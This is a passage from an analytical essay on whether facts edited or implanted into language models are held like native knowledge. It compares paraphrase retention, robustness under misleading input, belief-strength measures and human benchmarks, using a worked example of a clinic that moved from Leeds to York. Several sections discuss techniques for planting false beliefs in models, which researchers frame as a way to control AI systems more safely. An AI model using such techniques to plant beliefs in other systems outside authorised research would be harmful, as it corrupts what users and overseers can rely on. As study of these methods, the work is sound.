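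The scoring also hides scattered errors. A language model judged whether each answer fitted the false account, the true account or neither clearly. The team discarded answers in the last group, including ones with invented details that matched neither account. If F answers fit the false account and T fit the true one, the score is

F/(F + T).

Suppose a model gives 100 answers about baking temperatures, of which 60 match the implanted 450°F, 10 match the original 350°F and 30 give something else. The score leaves out those 30, so it is 60/70, or 86%, although only 60% of the answers contain the implanted fact. It measures how often the model gives the new fact rather than the old one, so it can't be compared with a native retention rate that counts every wrong answer.

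The tests also differ in how they score answers that mention neither account's details. The judge's instructions were to count such an answer as belief in the truth on questions about the consequences of a fact, but to discard it on numerical estimates. If 40 answers mention the false figure of 450°F, 10 mention the true figure of 350°F and 50 mention neither, the score for belief in the false fact is 40% under the first rule and 80% under the second.

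For events after the training cutoff, the unedited model often already treated the false version as plausible. It also refused to answer about half of the direct questions, compared with a fifth for the fine-tuned model, and the score excluded those refusals. High scores in this category are therefore weaker evidence that training created the belief.

### Native facts under pressure

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found that native facts can also be fragile. They selected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 sampled responses. When they then showed the model the same plausible but wrong answer from several supposed participants, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

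The size of the drop depended heavily on the setup. In a later test of the same model, also with unanimous wrong answers, accuracy was 81% for one group of facts and 62% for another. The researchers had divided the facts by how well the model answered related questions. Their score, neighbor-consistency belief, is

S = p × (p₁p₂…pₘ)^(1/m),

where p is the share of sampled answers to the main question that are right, and p₁ to pₘ are the same shares for m related questions. There were about eight related questions per fact. Because the formula multiplies the shares, one related question that the model always gets wrong brings the whole score to zero.

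For example, one model correctly answered that a railroad in Waldo County, Maine, had started in Belfast, but it also answered that Belfast was not in the county. When given a misleading passage that placed Burnham Junction in the county, it changed its answer for the starting point to Burnham Junction.

The main experiments compared the highest-scoring 35% of facts with the lowest-scoring 35%. Across the four models tested, misleading input from one participant lowered accuracy by 11 to 19 percentage points on the high-scoring facts and by 23 to 29 points on the low-scoring ones. The low-scoring facts were also more obscure and more difficult, so poor links to related knowledge may not be the only cause of the larger drop.

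The Burnham Junction answer resembles reversion because the model replaced the native fact with one particular rival, not a random place. This weakens the case that the reversions in Xie and colleagues' experiment are peculiar to edits, since those prompts also brought up the answer the model then gave. Settling the question would require testing the same prefixes on edited and native facts in the same model.

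### What still differs when direct answers match

Xu and colleagues also come closest to comparing new and native facts under pressure. They took 100 facts that Qwen2.5-32B had gotten wrong and taught them to the model in different ways. They trained one version on paraphrased questions and answers, and another on questions with supporting information. For a third, they took the paraphrase-trained model and trained it further to give the same answer whether or not other text came first.

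| Facts in Qwen2.5-32B | Asked directly (%) | After misleading participants (%) | After misleading sources (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native, high neighbor score | 100.0 | 84.0 | 87.2 |
| Native, low neighbor score | 99.6 | 74.0 | 79.2 |
| New, from paraphrases | 92.4 | 20.1 | 41.6 |
| New, with supporting information | 85.4 | 31.0 | 35.7 |
| New, trained across contexts | 93.0 | 58.1 | 63.0 |

The facts learned from paraphrases came within about eight points of native facts on direct questions but were much less accurate under pressure. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. The researchers chose the native facts because the model always got them right, and the new ones because it got them wrong, so the new facts were probably more obscure. The amount of misleading text may also have differed between the two experiments. But obscurity is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since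 training across contexts roughly doubled accuracy under pressure on the same 100 facts. That improvement also shows that facts added after pretraining need not be this fragile.

Slocum and colleagues found similar results for facts implanted with synthetic documents. Plausible facts withstood challenges well, while egregious ones often failed when the model had to criticize them, even if it used them when answering ordinary questions. An egregious claim contradicts the model's native knowledge at many points, so it competes with more than one old answer.

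Implanting a fact can also affect unrelated knowledge. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* asked models whether things such as Hogwarts and an invented substance called orrenite were real or fictional. Models trained on synthetic documents about a single false fact lost some of their ability to tell real things from fictional ones, although their scores on three general benchmarks hardly changed. A paraphrase test of the implanted fact would not detect this loss.

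Large numbers of edits can change how a model handles evidence. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (2026) edited a thousand facts and then gave the model documents about facts that nobody had edited. The model became much worse at judging when to trust a document over its own knowledge, even though its accuracy on multiple-choice reasoning was unchanged. The damage was also not visible in the model's average degree of trust, because the edits reduced how much that trust varied between cases. This is another reason to measure the native baseline on the unedited model.

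## How much unevenness should count against an edit

Suppose a clinic has moved from Leeds to York. A language model learned the old location in pretraining, so an engineer edits it to give the new one. The edit works on its base prompt. A tester then asks for the clinic's location using 20 other wordings, and the model answers York to 14 of them, a retention of 70%. It answers Leeds to four, all of which put the clinic's name at the end of the question. The last two are garbled, and the model replies with the year the clinic opened. For comparable native facts, such as the locations of other clinics, the model answers correctly on an average of 17 of the 20 wordings, or 85%. It fails on the garbled pair and one other.

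How bad this is depends on the standard. One could count all six failures against the edit, or only the three that exceed the native rate. One could also conclude that the model only partly believes the clinic is in York, and judge its native facts the same way. The harshest view is that a model this inconsistent believes neither edited nor native facts.

### Counting every failure

An edit is meant to change a fact, and a clinic's location does not depend on how someone asks about it, so the new answer should hold however the question is worded. Editing benchmarks apply this standard. *BetaEdit* (2026) compares editing methods on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. After 300 CounterFact edits, AlphaEdit scored 98.5% on base prompts and 74.1% on paraphrases, so its retention was about 74% to 75%. The results for the unedited model show only how often it already gave the new answers (0.3%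 on base prompts and 0.2% on paraphrases). They don't show how consistently it recalls its native facts when prompts are reworded, so readers will naturally compare the 74.1% with a perfect score.

One argument for strictness is that failures under rewording are evidence of how an edit works. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* argues that nothing currently guarantees that an edit has changed what the model associates with the meaning of a query, rather than just created a shortcut from certain words to a new answer. A tester who excuses failed paraphrases would be ignoring one of the few visible signs of such a shortcut.

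There is also a theoretical argument. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase and colleagues treat an ideal Bayesian reasoner as the gold standard for changing beliefs. Such a reasoner assigns probabilities to claims, not sentences, so two wordings of the same claim must get the same probability. Even if claims A and B are only nearly equivalent, the rules of probability require that

|P(A) − P(B)| ≤ P(A and not B) + P(B and not A).

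Suppose there is a 2% chance that the clinic is "based in" York without having its "main building" there, or the reverse. The probabilities of the two claims can then differ by at most two percentage points, so the slight difference in meaning can't justify a model switching its answer from York to Leeds when the wording changes.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Are language models rational?* why anything that aims at the truth should follow these rules. They measure inaccuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability assigned to each claim and its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any set of probabilities that breaks the rules, some set that obeys them has a better score whatever the facts turn out to be.

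In the clinic example, suppose the model assigns York a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.3 under another. The table compares this with assigning the average, 0.6, under both wordings. Lower scores are better.

| Probability of York under the two wordings | Brier score if the clinic is in York | Brier score if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

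The consistent model does better by 0.18 in both cases. Inconsistency under rewording is therefore a disadvantage even for someone who doesn't know where the clinic is.

But the same calculation applies to native facts. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model's beliefs at any given time should be coherent, whether it acquired them through training or editing. They don't consider the edit itself rational or irrational, because people make it from outside the model. By their coherence standard, the clinic edit has six failures and the average native fact has three. Their argument gives no reason to hold only the edited fact to a perfect score.

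It also doesn't apply to every model. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish irrational systems, which break norms of rationality, from arational ones, such as toasters, to which those norms don't apply. They argue that a model trained only to predict text is arational, because its training text contains contradictions and a good predictor should reproduce them. Human feedback that rewards truthful answers can give a model's internal states the further aim of truth, and then the norms apply. If this is right, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J broke no rational norm when they gave inconsistent answers after the edits described earlier. In models tuned to be truthful, the aims of prediction and truth conflict, so an inconsistent answer could be either a failure of rationality or a successful imitation of inconsistent text.

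Hase and colleagues give reasons not to demand full coherence from an edited model. A person who learns something puzzling thinks about it for a while and then moves on, which is usually sensible. An edit also comes without a source or evidence, so a rational agent told only that the Space Needle is in London might well refuse to believe it. These points excuse a model that misses a distant consequence of an edit, but they are much weaker excuses for failing a paraphrase, because recognizing a paraphrase takes almost no further thought. And an agent that rejected the edit about the clinic would answer "Leeds" to every wording of the question, not just to four of them.

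### Counting only failures beyond the native rate

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth by how closely an edited fact resembles native ones. By this standard, the clinic edit has an excess loss of 15 percentage points, which accounts for three of its six failures.

The best argument for this approach is that an edit is limited by the abilities of the model it changes. If the model can't locate any clinic when the question is garbled, we can't learn anything about the edit from its failures on garbled questions. The approach also suits the purpose of Slocum and colleagues, who want to make AI safer by controlling what models take to be true. They argue that this requires models to treat implanted information as genuine knowledge.

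However, an edited fact can survive rewording at least as well as a native fact without behaving like one. On Wikidata5m, the small model that Hase and colleagues corrected was far more consistent on its edited facts than on the native facts it got right. Under an excess-loss measure, this would count as a great success. But these edited facts behave very differently from genuine ones, so they could fall short on belief depth. That is a drawback for someone who wants the new fact to be indistinguishable from the rest, although someone correcting an error would benefit from the extra consistency.

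A larger problem is that the baseline can change. Suppose the same clinic edit were made in a weaker model, whose native facts also survive only 14 of the 20 wordings on average. The excess loss would be zero, although the model would give the same wrong answers about the clinic. If later training raised native retention to 85% without changing any answers about the clinic, the edit would then be 15 points worse than normal.

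In the weaker model, someone defending the edit could point out that native facts fail in the same way. This is a good reply to the charge that the editing method damaged the fact or left it unusually shallow. To conclude that the failures don't matter, the defender would also need the premise that native facts in this model are steady enough either to rely on or to count as beliefs.

Engineers usually edit a fact because a mistake about it matters more than most, so people's willingness to use a model despite its native errors doesn't establish that premise. Another argument for the premise assumes that the model has beliefs, which is part of what is in dispute. On this argument, native facts are the clearest examples of those beliefs, so however they behave is how belief behaves in a model. Comparing an edit with native facts can show that the edit is no worse than the model's other knowledge,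 but it can't show that this standard is good enough.

### Believing something to a degree

Perhaps we shouldn't expect a yes-or-no verdict on belief. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) describes believing something as matching a stereotype, a cluster of dispositions that people associate with the belief. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will typically say so when asked, look there when they want a beer, offer one to a thirsty guest and feel surprised to find the fridge empty. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. The more of them a person has, and the more central they are to the stereotype, the more accurate it is to say that the person has the belief.

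Some people fall in the middle. Schwitzgebel introduced the term "in-between believing" for this in *In-Between Believing* (2001). One example in the 2002 paper is Ellen, a student of Spanish who sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine and would defend the rule in a debate. Yet when she speaks, she correctly uses words such as "anarquista" as masculine when they refer to a man. According to Schwitzgebel, once we have described all these tendencies, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

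The account also allows for excuses. Joe may believe there is beer in his fridge but not offer any because he is stingy or doesn't understand his guest's language. Neither counts against his having the belief. Schwitzgebel gives no firm rule for deciding what to excuse, but one consideration is whether the failure is confined to a narrow set of circumstances or makes failures elsewhere more likely.

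In the clinic example, the two garbled questions resemble Joe's failure to understand his guest, so we can excuse them. That removes two failures from each score, leaving 14 successes out of 18 for the edit and 17 out of 18 for the average native fact, and widens the gap slightly, from 15 percentage points to about 17. The four answers of "Leeds" are harder to excuse. A person who knew the clinic was in York would not say Leeds just because the clinic's name came last. But these failures are confined to one type of question, so it is fair to say that the model has most of the dispositions that go with believing the clinic is in York, and loses them when the clinic's name comes last.

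Whether to shorten this to "the model believes it" depends on why someone is asking. Schwitzgebel describes a child who has memorized that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but isn't sure who the Pilgrims were. It is natural to say she believes it when discussing how she will do on a quiz about dates, but not when discussing European settlement.

*Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, by Schwitzgebel, considers a related case: people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but tend to act as if they were not. It treats this as in-between believing too. An edited model that answers York when asked directly but gives patients directions to Leeds would be similar. Models edited with AlphaEdit came close to this in tests by Slocum and colleagues, where they mostly failed to use the new facts in related tasks.

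#### Uneven belief and uncertainty

In-between belief is different from being unsure. Hofweber and colleagues propose measuring how strongly a model believes a claim by asking whether it is true and adding up the probabilities of all the ways the model might agree or disagree. The strength of belief is then

agreement/(agreement + disagreement).

Strength of belief excludes evasive answers. If a model has a 45% chance of agreeing that the clinic is in York, a 5% chance of disagreeing and a 50% chance of avoiding the question, its strength of belief is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. If a model scores 0.95 under one wording and 0.05 under another, the average of 0.5 wrongly suggests that it is undecided, when it is confident that the clinic is in York under the first wording and confident that it isn't under the second.

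Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, thinks that degrees of belief can still handle such cases. On this view, an in-between belief is one that varies greatly in strength with context. That can be rational if the context supplies new information. But moving the clinic's name to the end of a question supplies no information about where the clinic is, so the change in the model's answer is just instability. Either way, a tester should report how the answers vary between wordings instead of only averaging them.

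Rowbottom also objects to talk of the "proportion" of dispositions a person has, because it is unclear how many there are or how to count them. The same objection applies to retention, since 70% is a proportion of the 20 wordings that the tester happened to choose. If the tester swapped the four questions that end with the clinic's name for ordinary ones, and the model got those right, retention would be 90%. On Schwitzgebel's account, a count is not enough, because some dispositions are more central than others. Answering a plain question correctly should matter more than answering an odd one correctly.

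Rowbottom also objects to an example from the 2001 paper. As a student, Schwitzgebel knew the surname of Konstantin, who lived across the hall. Later in life, he will go through a period of recalling it in some situations but not in others. Rowbottom replies that Schwitzgebel would have failed to recall it even as a student if he had been drunk enough, so by this test every belief is in-between. If every failure counted, every native fact in a language model would be in-between too. The 2002 paper's excuses help here, since Schwitzgebel doesn't count a temporary mental shutdown against a belief. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject the account altogether.

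#### Applying the account to models

Schwitzgebel designed this account for people, and a central part of it is conscious experience, such as feeling surprised at an empty fridge. Paraphrase tests can't show whether language models have such experiences, but the part of the account about behavior can still be useful.

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase and colleagues use a less demanding definition of belief that avoids this problem. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that calling a raccoon's internal state a belief is useful because it helps predict what the raccoon will do. They list several properties of beliefs, including sensitivity to new information and some logical consistency, and note that all of them come in degrees. They warn that a very demanding definition would exclude many things that people sincerely say they believe.

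Before editing, the researchers' models gave matching answers to 69.5% of paraphrase pairs on zsRE and 25.8% on Wikidata5m. The researchers called this limited evidence of belief and accepted that a reader might reasonably set the bar higher, but they kept using the word "belief". An account that treats belief as a matter of degree can describe both figures, but it doesn't set the level of consistency at which belief begins.

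Schwitzgebel observes that people find an uneven pattern less strange and less objectionable when it is familiar. For example, many people can recognize an old classmate's surname but can't recall it unprompted, and few find this alarming. This helps explain why it is so appealing to defend an edit by showing that native facts fail in the same way, since the comparison makes the edit's failures familiar. But the model still has fewer of the dispositions that go with a full belief.

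### Whether a low baseline discredits both

Schwitzgebel concedes that the stereotypes would be of little use if cases like Ellen's were the norm. Such cases may be the norm for some language models. The small open models in *Hallucination-R1*, for example, often lost a correct answer after one difficult paraphrase. Someone could conclude that doing no worse than this is too low a standard for an edit.

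Hofweber and colleagues point out that storing information is not enough for belief. People can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow believes anything. An unreliable model might likewise be a source from which people can extract facts if they find the right wording.

In a related criticism from 2023, Pinter and Elhadad argued, according to Hase and colleagues, that people should not treat language models as editable stores of knowledge because the models are neither knowledgeable nor editable enough. Their alternatives included updating the documents a model retrieves when it answers. Their argument is mainly about what to build, and the stronger claim that models have no beliefs at all needs separate support.

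Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, offer a way to test that claim. They set out four requirements for treating something inside a model as a representation of what it believes:

- accuracy, meaning that it marks mostly true claims as true on subjects where the model should know the answers;
- coherence, meaning that it roughly follows the rules of logic and probability and doesn't change when someone rewords a claim;
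- uniformity, meaning that researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects;
- use, meaning that the model relies on it to produce its output.

Native inconsistency bears most directly on coherence, one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements for belief. They note that the philosopher Donald Davidson considered coherence a precondition for having any beliefs, but they treat all four requirements as matters of degree. They expect models to be only coherent enough for the idea of belief to be useful, as people are. If no representation met the requirements, they think saying that the model had beliefs would not help much.

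These requirements apply to a representation inside the model, not directly to its answers. When the edited model answers Leeds because the clinic's name comes last, its internal representation may mark the claim about York as false under that wording, which would be a failure of coherence. Or the representation may stay the same and something later in the network may produce the wrong answer. If that happened often, the model would fail the use requirement instead. A paraphrase test detects both problems but can't distinguish them.

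Measurements of these representations can also be unreliable. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an earlier test of probes that classified statements as true or false with over 80% accuracy. When statements containing "not" were added to the test, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even with some negated statements in the training data. They conclude that those probes had not found a representation of belief, though the result doesn't rule out that one exists.

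Failures also tend to cluster on particular facts, as they did in *Hallucination-R1*, so a model with a low average can still have steady beliefs about many others. It could believe that Paris is in France and have nothing like a belief about where an obscure railroad began. A low average discredits only the general claim that the model believes whatever it can answer once.

By the same reasoning, an edited fact that is steady under rewording could be a good candidate for belief even if the model's average native fact is not one. Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements do not exclude a fact because someone put it there, and their accuracy requirement allows individual false beliefs as long as most are true.

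Philosophers usually require knowledge, unlike belief, to be true and well supported, so an edit that puts the Space Needle in London could never count as knowledge. Partly for this reason, Hase and colleagues wrote about belief in their 2021 paper. A low baseline of consistency is a stronger objection to saying that a model knows a fact than to saying that it believes it, because an answer that depends on the wording of the question is poorly supported even when it is right.

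### The human standard

If neither perfection nor the model's own native facts are a satisfactory standard, another option is to compare edited models with people. Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024), in *TAXI*, gave both the same questions. Their dataset contains 976 edits that move something into a new category, such as turning a cobra into a dog. The questions test whether the person or model then attributes the properties of a dog to the cobra, such as barking.

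The team edited Llama-2-7B with fine-tuning and ROME, and also tried stating the new category in the prompt. They recruited 19 people in the United States, who each answered 100 multiple-choice questions. Each question began with an instruction to imagine that the subject belonged to the new category. The participants answered 86.8% correctly, and the best got 95 right.

The table separates properties that the old and new categories share from those that should change. Powell and colleagues call the score for changed properties "consistency", but it measures whether a consequence follows from an edit, not whether two paraphrases get the same answer.

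| Who answered | Shared properties: correct (%) | Changed properties: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Llama-2 | 78 | 14 |
| After fine-tuning | 73 | 23 |
| After ROME | 76 | 43 |
| New category stated in the prompt | 91 | 47 |
| People | 91 | 86 |

On the changed properties, people scored nearly twice as high as the best editing method and exactly twice as high as ROME. Fine-tuning did no better than guessing. The unedited model's 14% doesn't measure how consistent its own knowledge is, because the old properties it kept giving were correct without the edit.

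Some properties are shared by the old and new categories. A pit bull has four legs whether it is a dog or a cat, so a correct answer before the edit should still be correct afterward. ROME scored 76% on these properties and the unedited model scored 78%, so the edit did almost no harm relative to the model's native rate. Both scores were well below the human score of 91%. The unedited model also reached 91% when its prompt included the new category, so it could do better than 78%, although naming the category probably made the properties easier to guess.

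Even so, 86.8% is not a human retention rate. The participants didn't have to remember anything, since each question restated the new category, and they weren't answering one question in several wordings. They were also imagining, which Hofweber and colleagues give as an example of a mental state that, unlike belief, isn't defective when it is false. Someone can work out that a cobra would bark if it were a dog and still not believe it is one. The results show that people reason well from a supposition, which makes it harder to excuse edited models by calling the task unreasonable, but they don't show how steady people's own beliefs are.

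A human standard for the clinic edit would need a different experiment. Researchers could tell people who knew the clinic was in Leeds that it had moved to York, wait a week, and then ask them where it is now, using the same 20 wordings. Some would probably forget and say Leeds. It would be more surprising if someone answered York to most of the questions but Leeds whenever the clinic's name came last.

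### The user's verdict and the verdict on belief

For a patient who wants to find the clinic, the only question is how often the model gives the wrong answer. This depends on how people really ask. If fᵢ is the share of users who choose wording i, and mᵢ is the chance that the model gets that wording wrong, the overall error rate is

Σ fᵢmᵢ.

If all 20 wordings are equally common, 30% of patients get a wrong answer, including 20% who get directions to Leeds. If only 2% of patients put the clinic's name last and 1% ask a garbled question, the error rate is 3%. If half of them put the name last, it is at least 50%. Reversion is also worse for the patient than most other errors, because Leeds sounds plausible, while an answer that gives the year the clinic opened is obviously wrong.

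Native retention can help an engineer decide what to do next, although it is not part of this calculation. In the original example, about half of the edit's failures also occur with native facts, so adding the clinic's new address to the model's prompt or to documents it can search might help more than a better editing method. For a user, the failures of native facts are a reason to repair those facts too.

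Published paraphrase scores may slightly overstate how well corrections work. Many tests replace a true answer with a false one, and Hase and colleagues found that correcting a mistake is harder than switching to another answer the model might plausibly have given. On zsRE, their editor carried the new answer over to 97.0% of paraphrases after such a switch and 94.5% after a correction.

The number of edits matters much more. In the *BetaEdit* comparison, MEMIT scored 97.0% on base prompts and 70.8% on paraphrases after 300 CounterFact edits. After 5,000, they fell to 85.3% and 58.3%, so retention dropped from 70–73% to 51–68%. AlphaEdit, which had done slightly better than MEMIT after 300 edits, scored zero on base prompts after 5,000. An engineer who plans thousands of corrections can't assume that each will last as well as the clinic edit did alone.

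The verdict on belief depends on the native baseline, but the user's verdict does not. The stronger model answers consistently about native facts in 17 of the 20 wordings. Against that baseline, it is reasonable to say that the model largely believes the clinic is in York, but less firmly than it believes comparable facts. Its failures on garbled questions don't count against this, but its answers of "Leeds" do, because its answers about other clinics' locations mostly stay the same under those wordings.

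In the weaker model, native facts hold up under only 14 wordings, so the edit is about as robust as anything else the model has learned about clinics. But "belief" then describes all those facts less well, including the native ones. Patients asking about this clinic would get the same answers from either model.
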